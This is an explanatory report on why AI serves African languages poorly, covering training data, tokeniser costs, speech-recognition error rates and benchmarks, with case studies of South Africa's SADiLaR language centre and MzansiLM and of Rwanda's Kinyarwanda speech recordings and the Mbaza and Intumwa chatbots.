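# Bringing African Languages into AI: Public Funding, Digital Services, Computing Access and Research Partnerships

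## Why African languages are poorly served by AI, and what governments and funders can change

Africans speak more than 2,000 languages. Chatbots, translation tools and voice assistants work well in only a small number of them, and companies offer none for most of the rest. Companies have had little commercial reason to change this, so governments, development agencies, foundations and research networks have begun to pay for recordings, text, models and computing time.

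AI serves African languages poorly because it has too little data to learn from, a shortage that has little to do with how many people speak a language. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or recorded speech for AI to learn from. Hausa has more than 70 million speakers in West Africa and isiZulu has over 12 million in South Africa, yet both are low-resource (African Business, *Not lost in translation*, June 2026). *Natural Language Processing for African Languages* (Adelani, 2022) classes every indigenous language of sub-Saharan Africa as low-resource.

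### How a language model learns from text

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Software called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually follows would get a slightly higher probability next time. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns the grammar, facts and habits of expression in its training text. It learns very little of a language that hardly appears there, apart from what carries over from related languages.

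A second stage, fine-tuning, trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of data. It depends on what the model learned in pretraining, but even a small amount of data can help considerably. Adelani adapted an existing multilingual model to 17 African languages, including nine absent from its original pretraining, and found that a few thousand well-translated sentences were enough to improve news translation considerably.

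Pretraining text comes largely from the internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists public web data, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, and notes that output quality varies by language. African languages make up a tiny part of the web. Azime, Alabi and colleagues' *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a widely used collection of more than four billion non-English web documents. Russian accounts for 13.3% of the documents and French for about 7%. On Wikipedia, African languages' combined share is less than 5% of articles, and Egyptian Arabic supplies an outsized part of that.

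Tokenisers, which split text into the pieces that a language model processes, make many African languages more expensive to use. Developers design them around the languages they have the most text in, so words in other languages are split into more pieces, called tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compares how many tokens the same content takes in different languages. With OpenAI's o200k tokeniser, Hausa needs 1.35 times as many tokens as English, Swahili 1.54 times, isiZulu 2.26 times and Amharic, which uses a non-Latin script, 7.37 times. AI companies usually charge by the token, so an Amharic service pays several times as much as an English one for the same message. A different tokeniser can reduce this gap. With the one in Google's Gemma 4, Amharic needs 2.47 times as many tokens as English.

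### How speech recognition learns, and how to count its errors

Speech recognition software, which turns spoken words into text, needs recordings with exact transcripts, and these are scarcer than web pages. During training, the software predicts the words in a recording, and the training program compares the prediction with the transcript and adjusts the software's parameters to make the correct words more likely. Many newer recognisers first learn the general patterns of speech from recordings without transcripts, so developers need fewer hours of transcribed speech, though they still need some.

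The usual measure of quality is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, omitted and inserted words as a percentage of the words spoken.

WER = 100 × (substitutions + omissions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a nurse says, "The clinic in the village opens at eight on Monday," and the speech recogniser writes, "The clinic in village opens at eighty on next Monday." It has left out the second "the", replaced "eight" with "eighty" and inserted "next". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. A lower WER is better. Because insertions count as errors, a recogniser that produces long runs of invented words can score above 100%.

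Word error rate counts all three mistakes equally, although only "eighty" leaves a patient not knowing the opening time. It also penalises languages such as isiZulu, which often use one long word where English uses several, because a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong. For this reason, Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard*, which compares 53 models on 61 African languages, also reports character error rate, the same calculation applied to letters.

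*Lessons from advancing African language AI and insights on data scaling*, by the non-profit CLEAR Global, compiles experiments in which researchers trained the same speech recogniser on increasing amounts of data. In Kinyarwanda, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 reached a word error rate of 10.9% after 100 hours of training data and 9.8% after 200. A smaller model needed 500 hours to get below 10%. Pooling several languages and models, CLEAR Global estimates that each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by about 19%, for example from 20% to roughly 16%. It offers this estimate as an illustration only, and its Kinyarwanda figures show a smaller cut of about 10% between 100 and 200 hours.

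Bad transcripts can cancel the benefit of more hours of recorded speech. With about 140 hours of Kikuyu, a speech recogniser's error rate got no lower than 25%, and samples from that dataset had missing transcripts, stray tags and letters encoded in two different ways. With 120 hours of noisy Fulani data, the lowest error rate was 40%.

### Why so little text and speech exists

Most African states govern and teach in a language that came with colonial rule. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) counts 512 indigenous languages in Nigeria. Three have regional recognition, but the official language is English. Laws, textbooks, newspapers and government websites, the kinds of text that end up in training data, therefore appear in English, French or Portuguese. Official status for an African language may change little in practice. The African Union recognises Kiswahili, yet Adebara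 and colleagues found its website and official documents still in English and French.

More than 80% of Senegalese speak Wolof as a first or second language, and it dominates daily life, the media and election campaigns. A 1971 decree made it one of six national languages, but French remained the language of schools and administration. Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026) report in *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* that, as a result, whole generations learned to write only in French, few people follow the official Wolof spelling, and social media posts in Wolof are so inconsistent that software struggles with them. Joola, another of the six, is broadcast on local radio but rarely written. The broadcasts can't be used to train speech recognition software unless someone archives and transcribes them.

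A bilingual teaching programme now covers 7,325 of Senegal's 11,181 primary schools, so this may slowly change. Adebara calls the waste in the meantime "language data flaring", after the gas that oil producers burn off because they have not arranged to use it.

### How large the gap is now

A 2025 study summarised by African Business found that twenty language models, large and small, supported 41 African languages between them. The models handled only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy consistently, and over 98% of the continent's languages had no support.

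Counts of supported languages depend heavily on what a company chooses to list. In *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) point out that three 2024 models, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, listed no African language as officially supported. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the broadest test of African languages so far. Meta, by contrast, advertises speech recognition for 1,600 languages.

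Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or recordings that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The broadest one for African languages is Sahara, which Adebara and colleagues assembled from 30 public datasets covering 16 tasks. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall average, 38.85 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 36.94. The average combines different measures, from accuracy on multiple-choice questions to word overlap in translations, so it is better for ranking models than for judging any one of them. Sahara covers 517 languages, but for 472 of them it tests only whether a model can name the language.

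The AfroBench benchmark covers 64 languages and allows comparison with English. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues first published it as *AfroBench* (2023) and later enlarged it. A shorter version has seven tasks in 14 African languages, and the newest models with published scores on it date from 2025. GPT-4.1 averages 67.0 in the African languages and 81.0 in English, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averages 66.5 and 79.7, according to tables in Azime and colleagues. Gemma 3, whose trained parameters anyone can download, averages 52.6 and 79.5. Translation into African languages was among the weakest tasks for all three models.

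These scores are more than a year out of date, and the best models have since closed most of the gap on at least one kind of test. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, as of November 2026, gives results on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's own English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. In the October 2025 version, the best Claude result in Yoruba was 78.9%. The comparison is rough because the two versions use different translations of the questions, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Smaller and cheaper models still score lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% in Yoruba, and a public service with millions of users would probably run on a model of that class.

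Model performance in two languages with tens of millions of speakers also doesn't predict performance in Wolof or Twi. In *AfrIFact*, a fact-checking test from April 2026, models consistently scored higher in English than in African languages, and their scores in Wolof, Twi and Yoruba were among the lowest. GPT-5.2 did far better than the other models tested.

In speech the gap remains wide. Awobade, Sanni and colleagues (2026), in *AfriVox*, tested ten recognisers and multimodal models on recordings in 20 African languages and published these error rates in March 2026:

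| WER (%), Awobade and colleagues, March 2026 | Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.0 Flash (Google) | Omnilingual ASR 7B (Meta) | Sahara v2 (Intron) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 9.3 | 6.6 | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| Swahili | 62.8 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 11.5 |
| Yoruba | 93.8 | 27.4 | 32.0 | 17.7 |
| Hausa | 95.1 | 31.4 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | – | 40.4 | 26.6 | 10.5 |
| Amharic | 165.8 | 57.5 | 23.6 | 27.5 |
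| Sesotho | – | 161.4 | 64.3 | 19.8 |

Whisper officially supports Yoruba, Hausa and Amharic, but its output in them is close to useless. Gemini is good in Swahili but fails in Sesotho. The last column shows results for a research model from Intron, a speech company that employs several of the paper's authors. The model is unrelated to the Sahara benchmark. A model made for African speech beats much larger general models in most rows, which suggests that the right data matters more here than model size. The same researchers also fine-tuned an open model on about 280 hours each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, using four consumer graphics cards, and cut its error rate by up to 54%.

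### What a ministry can learn from a score

A ministry choosing between two speech recognisers for a health line can use a table like this to draw up a shortlist, but the table doesn't show how well either would transcribe real callers. For the medical recordings in AfriVox, for instance, native speakers translated written doctor–patient conversations and read them aloud, which sounds different from an elderly caller on a bad connection. The scoring also removes accent and tone marks before counting errors, so a Yoruba transcript can lose the marks that distinguish one word from another and still score perfectly.

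Older test material can also inflate a model's score, because material that has been online for years may have ended up in the training data. On African-accented English, Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 10% and 13% on two older public datasets, but 19% and 26% on two newer ones. Awobade and colleagues suspect that the older datasets leaked into the training data, though the newer recordings may be harder.

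For text, a model's score depends heavily on the form of the question. In *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI tested seven models on images and questions about African culture in 16 languages. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 78% right in English when it could choose from four options, but 38% when it had to produce the answer itself. The Yoruba and Swahili results above also come from multiple-choice questions, whereas a citizen asking about a vaccination schedule would need the model to produce the answer.

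Many African test sets are also translations from English. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) produced three of the most widely used ones this way. Translation is a quick way to get comparable scores, but the questions still reflect the concerns of the English originals. Adebara and colleagues add that the labels may no longer fit, since an English adjective can become a noun or a verb in Yoruba. Most African languages have no test set to consult, and FLEURS, the standard speech benchmark, includes only 21 of them. A ministry will therefore usually have to record and transcribe a few hours of speech from its own callers and test candidate systems on it.

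### Language policy, data and performance

Adebara and colleagues compared the data they had gathered with the language policies of African states and found that the 45 languages with more than one dataset generally have official status or are spoken by a large part of their country's population. Amharic has the most datasets, with 11, followed by Yoruba with ten and Hausa with nine. Models tend to do best in Swahili and Afrikaans, which are among the languages with the most data. The paper concludes that language policy influences what data is available, which in turn influences how well models perform.

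The second half of that chain is well supported. In the experiments that CLEAR Global collected, errors fell when researchers added training data and changed nothing else. Azime and colleagues found the same pattern in an observational study, which ranked 14 languages by the amount of web text and by GPT-4o's performance relative to English. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean identical order. They advise caution because the study covered so few languages.

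The evidence for the first step, from policy to data, is much weaker. "Official status or many speakers" combines two explanations that are hard to separate, because a widely spoken language attracts both government recognition and researchers' attention. Amharic was written for centuries before any modern language law, and that history could explain both its official status and the amount of text available. Sahara uses only public datasets, so it measures performance mainly in languages for which somebody has already paid for data. The study also did not follow any language through a change of policy, which would be stronger evidence.

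Wolof has been a national language since 1971, yet a 2026 survey cited by Mbaye and colleagues found only 32 papers on Wolof among more than 1,900 research papers. Legal recognition seems to achieve little if the language is not used in schools and offices. In South Africa, Tswana, Pedi and Tsonga have between 2.5 and 6 million speakers each, but Alabi and colleagues found all three among the 20 most-studied African languages. Population cannot explain that, but sustained public funding or a richer university system could.

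### Why companies underinvest

Even a government with no interest in language policy has an economic reason to pay for language data. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* starts from the fact that language data is nonrival: any number of organisations can use the same recordings at once. Suppose a good Hausa speech dataset costs $1 million and would be worth $300,000 to each of five companies. Their combined gain of $1.5 million would exceed the cost, so the dataset is worth making. But no single company will spend $1 million to gain $300,000, and if one does pay and shares the data, the other four benefit without paying, which economists call the free-rider problem.

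A company that keeps its data to itself avoids helping its rivals, but the next organisation then has to collect the same data again. For example, Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit for pregnant women and newborns, adapted its service with over a million real questions and answers of its own. The Center for Global Development describes such work as costly and arduous, and notes that data gathered for internal purposes may be of little use to anyone else.

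The other obstacle is that speakers of most African languages have little money to spend on software, so they may never bring in much revenue, even for local AI companies. If the five companies in the example valued the dataset at $50,000 each instead of $300,000, they would not fund it even if they coordinated. The benefit to patients, farmers and pupils could still far exceed the cost, but the companies would not earn that benefit as revenue.

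The argument for public funding is limited by the fact that companies already pay for some of this work. Google released WAXAL, an open speech dataset for 21 African languages, in February 2026, and no African government commissioned the work behind the latest Claude scores in Yoruba and Swahili. The think tank claims only that private firms are unlikely to reach the poorest people soon enough. Public money therefore probably adds least for written text in the largest languages, and more for speech, smaller languages, and local knowledge such as which treatments a district clinic has.

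### The policy levers

A policy lever is a measure that a government or institution can take to change an outcome. African governments and their funders have tried eight in this field:

- language-resource centres, which collect and maintain text, recordings and tools over many years, as in South Africa;
- public services in a local language, as with Kinyarwanda in Rwanda;
- data grants, such as those behind the speech recordings of African Next Voices;
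- licensing of material that already exists, such as Malawi's radio archives and published text in Chichewa;
- research partnerships, among them the African Languages Hub of Masakhane, a network of researchers on African language technology;
- state-commissioned models, such as those of N-ATLAS, the Nigerian government's programme;
- computing access, through prepaid time on a cloud company's machines or through data centres in Africa;
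- agreements between governments, such as the five-country alliance of 2026, ATLAS Umoja.

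## South Africa: long-term public funding for a national language-resource centre

The South African state has paid for language data and software since the early 2000s. In 2016 it gave this work long-term support by creating the South African Centre for Digital Language Resources (SADiLaR), which collects, maintains and distributes text, recordings and software for all the country's official languages. In 2024 SADiLaR was still the only centre of its kind in Africa, so South Africa is the best place to test whether steady public funding is enough to bring African languages into AI.

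### From the Constitution to a national centre

Under apartheid, English and Afrikaans were the languages of government and formal education. The 1996 Constitution made eleven languages official, nine of them African languages, and requires the state to take "practical and positive measures" to advance the languages it had marginalised. South African Sign Language has since become the twelfth official language. *African languages in the digital AI era* (Harun, 2026) reviews the laws that followed and finds a lasting gap between what they promise and what institutions do.

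Researchers began the work of turning the legal duty into software. In 1998 the linguist Justus Roux argued at a conference in Spain that the country needed speech recordings that many projects could reuse. In 2001 he began a speech technology project with money from a government innovation fund, according to *The Story of SADiLaR* (Meihuizen, 2025), a history the centre commissioned. The Cabinet approved a National Centre for Human Language Technologies (NCHLT) in 2008. According to Roux's *South African Centre for Digital Language Resources*, this was in practice an office in the Department of Arts and Culture that funded development projects. Its initials are still used for NCHLT Text, a small but clean collection of written material, for NCHLT Speech, a collection of recordings, and for basic tools that split text into words, label nouns and verbs, or pick out names.

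In 2012 the department set up a Resource Management Agency at North-West University to keep these datasets permanently and distribute them. Over about four years the agency gained 258 registered users, who downloaded 1,141 items. Of these users, 157 were South African and only seven came from other African countries. These numbers are small for a public service but less so for a specialist archive, since one developer can turn a dataset into a product that thousands of people use.

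The department had planned the agency for three years and extended it to four. Longer-term funding came from the science budget. In 2013 the Department of Science and Technology began work on a roadmap of research infrastructures, meaning large facilities and collections that a research community shares. It kept 13 of 17 proposals and approved seven for 2016/17. Its *South African Research Infrastructure Roadmap* (2016) lists the language centre alongside a nuclear medicine facility and a network of environmental observation sites. Roux, who became the centre's first director, was attracted by the long-term funding, which language projects had never had.

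This history partly supports the idea that language law can lead to language data. The link is easier to trace here than in comparisons between countries, because Roux based his case for the centre on the Constitution's eleven official languages. But the process was slow. The Cabinet's decision came twelve years after the Constitution, and the long-term grant came twenty years after it.

### Who pays, and how much

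One government department, now the Department of Science, Technology and Innovation, pays for the whole centre. The founders planned for it to run for 15 years and to receive R141 million over the first five (just under $10 million at the 2016 exchange rate), an average of R28 million a year. This planned total doesn't show what the department paid in any single year, and the funding section of SADiLaR's *Strategic Plan 2024–2029* (2024) contains no amounts.

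Funding for the 15-year roadmap was not fully secured when the department launched it. The department had budgeted for the medium-term costs of the first seven facilities but not for everything that would follow. ITWeb reported at the time that the whole roadmap would need about R501 million in 2019/20 and R827.5 million in 2020/21, and that officials still had to negotiate the funding with the Treasury.

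The department's own budget has also fluctuated. The government cut it from R10.9 billion to R10.6 billion during 2023/24, and it was R9.7 billion for 2024/25, according to Business Report's *Budget cuts to hit performance* (2024). The ministers announced R10.4 billion for 2026/27, according to the department's *Science, Technology and Innovation announces R10.4 billion budget for 2026/27 financial year*. That is still below the original 2023/24 figure, even before adjusting for inflation. These totals don't show what happened to SADiLaR's share, but a centre with a single funder has little protection if that funder has to cut spending. In its strategy, SADiLaR promises a plan to rely less on government and to look for partners in South Africa and abroad.

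### How the centre works

SADiLaR has a core team at North-West University and six partner groups called nodes. The University of Pretoria digitises books, magazines, newspapers and old recordings. North-West University's Centre for Text Technology builds text tools. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body, works on speech. The University of South Africa compiles wordnets, databases that link words by meaning. The other two nodes work on language testing and on how children learn to speak.

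Most projects start in the nodes and run for several years, and scientific advisory committees review them. The original plan also reserved part of the digitisation budget for outsiders. The centre held its first open calls in 2018 and now invites sponsorship applications every April and October, as North-West University's *SADiLaR announces 2026 first cycle sponsorship recipients* describes.

Much of the work is making existing material usable. In one project, staff removed the images, dates and page numbers from issues of *Nthavela*, a Xitsonga newspaper, published from 2012 to 2023, to leave clean text. In another, which runs from April 2024 to March 2027, the speech group is looking for existing recordings in ten languages and preparing them for speech technology. SADiLaR (2025) acknowledges in its information booklet that the country's languages remain under-resourced compared with many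 others, even after a decade of significant progress.

The centre's repository holds more than 400 records, including text collections, dictionaries, translated sentence pairs, speech data and software. A record can be anything from a short wordlist to a large set of recordings, so the total is a better guide to the variety of resources than to the amount of data.

Anyone may use the material for research free of charge. SADiLaR also counts business and industry among its potential users, but companies' use is subject to licence conditions. Some items, such as a package of spelling checkers for ten languages, are free for everybody. A start-up that wants to build a product with other items has to check the terms of each one first.

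The 2024–2029 strategy has six objectives: research, technology and resources, projects and services, governance, communication, and staff. Under technology, the centre promises to maintain its existing software, build a central terminology system and try out subtitling services for universities. It also plans more resources for sign language. The technology objective sets no target for hours of speech or words of text, so it will be hard to judge in 2029 whether the centre has met it. Data for AI is only part of SADiLaR's mandate, which also includes training humanities scholars in digital methods and helping universities carry out language policy. The booklet names academics as its main audience.

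### Which languages Autshumato translates

The centre's best-known software for public services is Autshumato, an open-source translation system that the Centre for Text Technology built. It learns from parallel texts, which contain the same sentences in two languages. North-West University's *Project SADiLaR* lists the systems covered in its sixth phase. Six translate from English into Afrikaans, isiZulu, Sepedi, Sesotho, Setswana and Xitsonga, and eight translate into English from those six languages plus isiNdebele and Tshivenda.

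If someone writes to a government office in isiNdebele, Autshumato can give the official a draft English translation, but it can't translate the reply into isiNdebele. None of the systems translates directly between two African languages.

More surprisingly, isiXhosa, the home language of 9.8 million people, appears on neither list, and nor does Siswati. SADiLaR has paid for parallel texts pairing each language with English, with 1.85 million words for isiXhosa and two million for Siswati. Anyone can use these texts to train a translation system, but the funding has not yet led to an Autshumato service in either language.

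Meihuizen writes that Autshumato improves the public's access to information and helps government to serve people. That is the system's purpose, but to judge whether it succeeds, we would need to know how many departments use it, for which documents, and how much correction the drafts need. There is better evidence for the quality of the spelling checkers. On a 20,000-word test text, each recognised at least 90% of correct words and caught at least 95% of errors. But they work only in Microsoft Office on Windows, so they do not help people who write mainly on a phone.

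### MzansiLM and the text behind it

In March 2026 researchers at the University of Cape Town released MzansiLM, which they believe is the first publicly available model of its type to target all eleven official written languages. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gathered text from eight public collections, removed duplicates and poor material, and trained the model from scratch. It has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training took about 27 hours on four university-owned GPUs, so the project's main shortage was text, not access to a GPU data centre.

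The training text came to 3.8 billion tokens, very unevenly divided:

| Language | Home speakers (millions) | Training tokens (millions) | Tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 14.6 | 320.2 | 22 |
| isiXhosa | 9.8 | 152.2 | 16 |
| Afrikaans | 6.4 | 2,475.9 | 389 |
| Sepedi | 6.0 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| English | 5.2 | 741.0 | 142 |
| Setswana | 5.0 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| Sesotho | 4.7 | 97.6 | 21 |
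| Xitsonga | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Siswati | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Tshivenda | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| isiNdebele | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The English figure is low because the researchers used only some of the English text available. For isiNdebele they found less than one token per speaker. Afrikaans has about 3,000 times as much text as isiNdebele. All these languages have had the same official status since 1996, but Afrikaans had already been a language of the state for decades. Sepedi is in some ways more worrying, because it has six million speakers and hardly more text per person than isiNdebele. Sesotho, a closely related language with fewer speakers in South Africa, has nearly 15 times as much, probably because the large web collections include Sesotho but not Sepedi.

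After cleaning, the state-funded NCHLT Text supplied 9.8 million words, about 0.4% of the total from all eight sources. Its share is probably much higher for the smallest languages, which have so little text on the web. Still, a programme that curates text by hand can't produce as much as newspapers, companies and ordinary users who write in a language every day.

The researchers also tried to correct the imbalance by limiting English and Afrikaans to a quarter of the training text each, which did not add any isiNdebele text. The model got worse, so they went back to the original mix.

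MzansiLM does well on narrow tasks for which the researchers fine-tuned it. When it had to turn structured data into isiXhosa sentences, it scored 20.65 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with a human-written answer. Aya, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, scored 8.9. On several other isiXhosa tasks, the researchers compared MzansiLM with Meta's Llama models, which have 560 times as many parameters:

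| isiXhosa task (score out of 100) | MzansiLM, best fine-tuned version | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 78.5 | 68.4 | 97.3 |
| Finding names in text | 48.4 | 8.2 | 89.9 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 30.5 | 68.6 | 88.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 21.9 | 41.3 | 65.9 |
| Recognising what a user wants | 1.0 | 34.3 | 97.3 |

The first two rows overstate how well MzansiLM compares with Llama. MzansiLM was trained on thousands of examples of some of these tasks, whereas Llama was given only instructions and perhaps a few examples. The Llama models also date from 2024, and the paper includes none of the leading commercial models. On reading comprehension questions with four possible answers, MzansiLM did no better than guessing, so a clinic or benefits office could not use it to answer questions.

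A version of AfroXLMR scores highest on four of the five tasks. AfroXLMR is an older type of model that can classify and label text but can't hold a conversation. Its developers made it by further training an existing multilingual model on African languages. For an institution sorting letters by subject, it is currently a better choice than a small model trained from scratch. Lombard and colleagues present MzansiLM as a baseline for other researchers, and its openness matters more for that purpose than its scores do.

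The evaluation covers eight of the eleven languages. It leaves out isiNdebele, Tshivenda and Xitsonga because the available test sets for them are scattered and don't match those for the other languages. The study therefore doesn't measure how well the model works in these three languages, which include those with the least training text.

SADiLaR is not listed among the project's funders. The National Research Foundation, another public body, paid part of the cost, along with a programme it runs with the telecoms company Telkom. But SADiLaR's researchers for isiXhosa and isiZulu, Andiswa Bukula and Rooweither Mabuya, were among the many people who helped create tests used to score MzansiLM, including the one for finding names. The centre's original plan provided for a salaried researcher in each official language. Such posts may help explain why Setswana, Sepedi and Xitsonga are among the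 most-studied African languages despite having so little text. Steady funding may well achieve more by keeping such researchers employed than by adding words to an archive.

### English in government and universities

English is the home language of 8.7% of South Africans, but it remains the main language of government and higher education. Harun finds that health messages, court notices and other official information are still mostly in English. His evidence comes from 57 publications, 16 policy documents and the websites and online systems of eight universities, so it supports a general judgement but not an exact figure for how much official information is in English.

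A 2020 national policy framework requires universities to develop African languages for teaching, research and administration. SADiLaR surveyed 25 of the 26 public universities to find out what resources they had for this. Language services such as translation were scarce and typically reserved for management. Many staff didn't know these services existed, and there was little or no money to use them. SADiLaR responded with a support programme of workshops, shared terminology and teaching materials.

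Harun describes university systems that let students choose an African language for the menus but keep English for teaching, assessment and administration. A student may use the menus in isiXhosa but write the essay in English, so the university produces hardly any new isiXhosa text.

The courts have given universities considerable discretion over the language of teaching. The Constitution guarantees education in an official language of one's choice only where this is reasonably practicable. In 2017 the Constitutional Court upheld the University of the Free State's move to teaching mainly in English, but in 2021 it found that the University of South Africa had acted unlawfully when it removed Afrikaans altogether. Both cases concerned Afrikaans, which already had textbooks and trained lecturers. A student who wanted to study engineering in Tshivenda would have a much weaker claim, because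 a university could argue that the materials do not exist. Public investment in terminology and software could gradually weaken that argument.

### What the centre counts as success

Meihuizen's history lists more than 180 training and awareness events, over 40 online talks and full membership of CLARIN, a European network of language-data centres. It also describes a digital dictionary of N\|uu, a language that had one fluent native speaker left. These are real achievements, and no company would have paid for the dictionary. But most of them show what the centre did rather than how it affected speakers of the languages.

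Its Wikipedia project comes closer. In 2024 SADiLaR, the Pan South African Language Board and Wikipedia volunteers trained writers at ten universities. Participants wrote 638 new articles in various languages and added more than 290,000 words. They produced 128 articles in isiNdebele in under a year, enough for Wikipedia to move the language out of its incubator and give it a full edition. This is very little text by the standards of web data, but Lombard and colleagues found only about 800,000 training tokens in isiNdebele, so even a few tens of thousands of words are a noticeable addition. Wikipedia's licence lets both companies and researchers reuse the text.

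The centre can train people to write in isiNdebele but can't require others to do so. It describes itself as an "enabling" body, and according to its university audit, success depends on the whole sector. The state is no longer the only source of money for recordings, since the Gates Foundation has funded African Next Voices, which includes South African languages. Daily official use is still missing. If the Department of Health routinely published its leaflets in isiNdebele, it would create new text every month and give its translators a reason to ask for a system that works in both directions.

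## Rwanda: from donated Kinyarwanda recordings to public services

Unlike in South Africa, foreign donors paid for much of Rwanda's language data, and government agencies quickly offered chatbots in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Volunteers recorded more than 2,000 hours of speech, and engineers used it to train speech recognition software. Chatbots for health information and financial complaints followed, but both began as text services that did not need the recordings.

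### Recording 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda

Common Voice is a website where volunteers read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, runs it and puts the recordings in the public domain, so anyone, including companies, can train software on them. The start-up Digital Umuganda, which organised the Kinyarwanda recordings, grew out of a Mozilla hackathon, an event where programmers build prototypes. Mozilla explained in 2021 that the start-up is named after umuganda, a Rwandan tradition of self-help and cooperation.

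Germany funded the work through its development agency, GIZ, which ran the FAIR Forward programme for the development ministry (BMZ) from 2019 to 2026 to support open AI in seven African and Asian countries. In *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit*, Dubey, Salvi and colleagues (2026) credit the programme with 36 open language datasets "serving over 1 billion speakers". This must be the number of people who speak the languages, since no known service built on the data has anywhere near that many users. GIZ published the report itself, without independent verification of the figures.

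Digital Umuganda uploaded written sentences to Common Voice for people to read aloud, and trained volunteers to record them well. The Rwanda Information Society Authority (RISA), the agency that leads the government's digital work, helped to collect the data, according to Mozilla. The New Times reported in *Local AI firm builds speech recognition for Kinyarwanda* that the utilities regulator was another partner. Men and women contributed almost equally, and the engineers who trained the first speech model checked that it recognised both equally well.

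Reading and checking sentences is tedious, and volunteers get little from it directly. *Creating community-driven datasets* (Krewer, 2023) reviewed the Kinyarwanda project and two others in East Africa and found that organisers kept people involved by making the work social. Volunteers seem to have joined mostly because someone approached them personally or through a group they already belonged to. The projects still needed money for coordination and quality control. The review offers useful practical detail, but GIZ commissioned it, and all twelve interviewees had worked on or contributed to the projects.

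By May 2021, more than 840 people had recorded over 1,700 hours of Kinyarwanda. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (March 2026) has 2,384 hours from 1,181 speakers. Volunteers have validated 2,002 of those hours. Krewer reported about 2,400 hours in March 2023, so the collection has hardly grown since. The average speaker contributed two hours, in clips of about five seconds.

Krewer writes that speech recognition of near-human quality requires 2,000 validated hours of recordings and at least 1,000 speakers, and Kinyarwanda now meets both requirements. A country starting today could probably manage with less, since newer software came close to a 10% word error rate in Kinyarwanda after training on 100 to 200 hours of speech. The recordings can also help developers working on related Bantu languages, as BMZ notes in *Voice technology infrastructure for artificial intelligence engine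 in Rwanda's local language (Kinyarwanda)*. Their main weakness is that people read every sentence from a screen, so software trained only on them has little data on how callers hesitate or switch into French.

### Mbaza, the Covid-19 chatbot

In July 2021 Rwanda's national health authority, the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, began offering information about Covid-19 through a chatbot called Mbaza, which means "ask me". Digital Umuganda developed it with GIZ's support. People used it through simple phone messages, without an internet connection, and could choose Kinyarwanda, English or French. According to the European Commission, which helped organise the hackathon where the project began, they could look up daily case numbers, symptoms, current restrictions and what to do after a positive test.

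The Commission put the number of users at 580,000 by December 2021, with about 15,000 on an average day. *Challenges & opportunities in building & accessing AI services in Rwanda*, a 2024 presentation by Digital Umuganda, reported 2.2 million unique users and 14 million answered questions, or about six per user. Rwanda has roughly eight million adults, so more than a quarter of them would have used Mbaza if every user was a different adult. But the developer counted the users itself and didn't explain in its slides how it identified a unique user. If it counted phone numbers, a person with two SIM cards would appear twice.

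Even if the count is too high by half, Mbaza reached a large audience, probably in part because it worked on basic phones. But the count does not measure whether Mbaza improved anyone's health. To find that out, researchers would have had to compare its users with similar people who did not have it, for example by introducing it in some districts earlier than in others and comparing vaccination rates.

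Mbaza's early success is also weak evidence of the value of the donated recordings. In December 2021 the Commission still described spoken conversation as a feature of the next version, so the first 580,000 users did not need speech recognition. The Commission lists a budget of €20 million, half of it from the EU, but this probably covers a much wider programme, so it can't be used to calculate a cost per user.

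### Intumwa, the central bank's complaints service

The National Bank of Rwanda, the country's central bank, uses a chatbot called Intumwa ("messenger") to take complaints about banks, insurers and mobile-money companies. Proto, a company based in Canada, supplies the software. The initial funding came from the Africa Digital Financial Inclusion Facility, which gave about $1 million in 2021 for complaints systems in Ghana, Rwanda and Zambia, according to TechAfrica News' *ADFI provides $1 million for AI-based national customer management systems* (2021).

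Before the Intumwa chatbot, central bank staff processed complaints about financial service providers by hand, and mainly literate men in towns knew what protection they had. Gasana (2022), in *Meet Intumwa Chatbot, Your Friend, If Your Financial Services Provider Isn't*, reported that customers could now complain online, by SMS or by telephone in Kinyarwanda, English or French.

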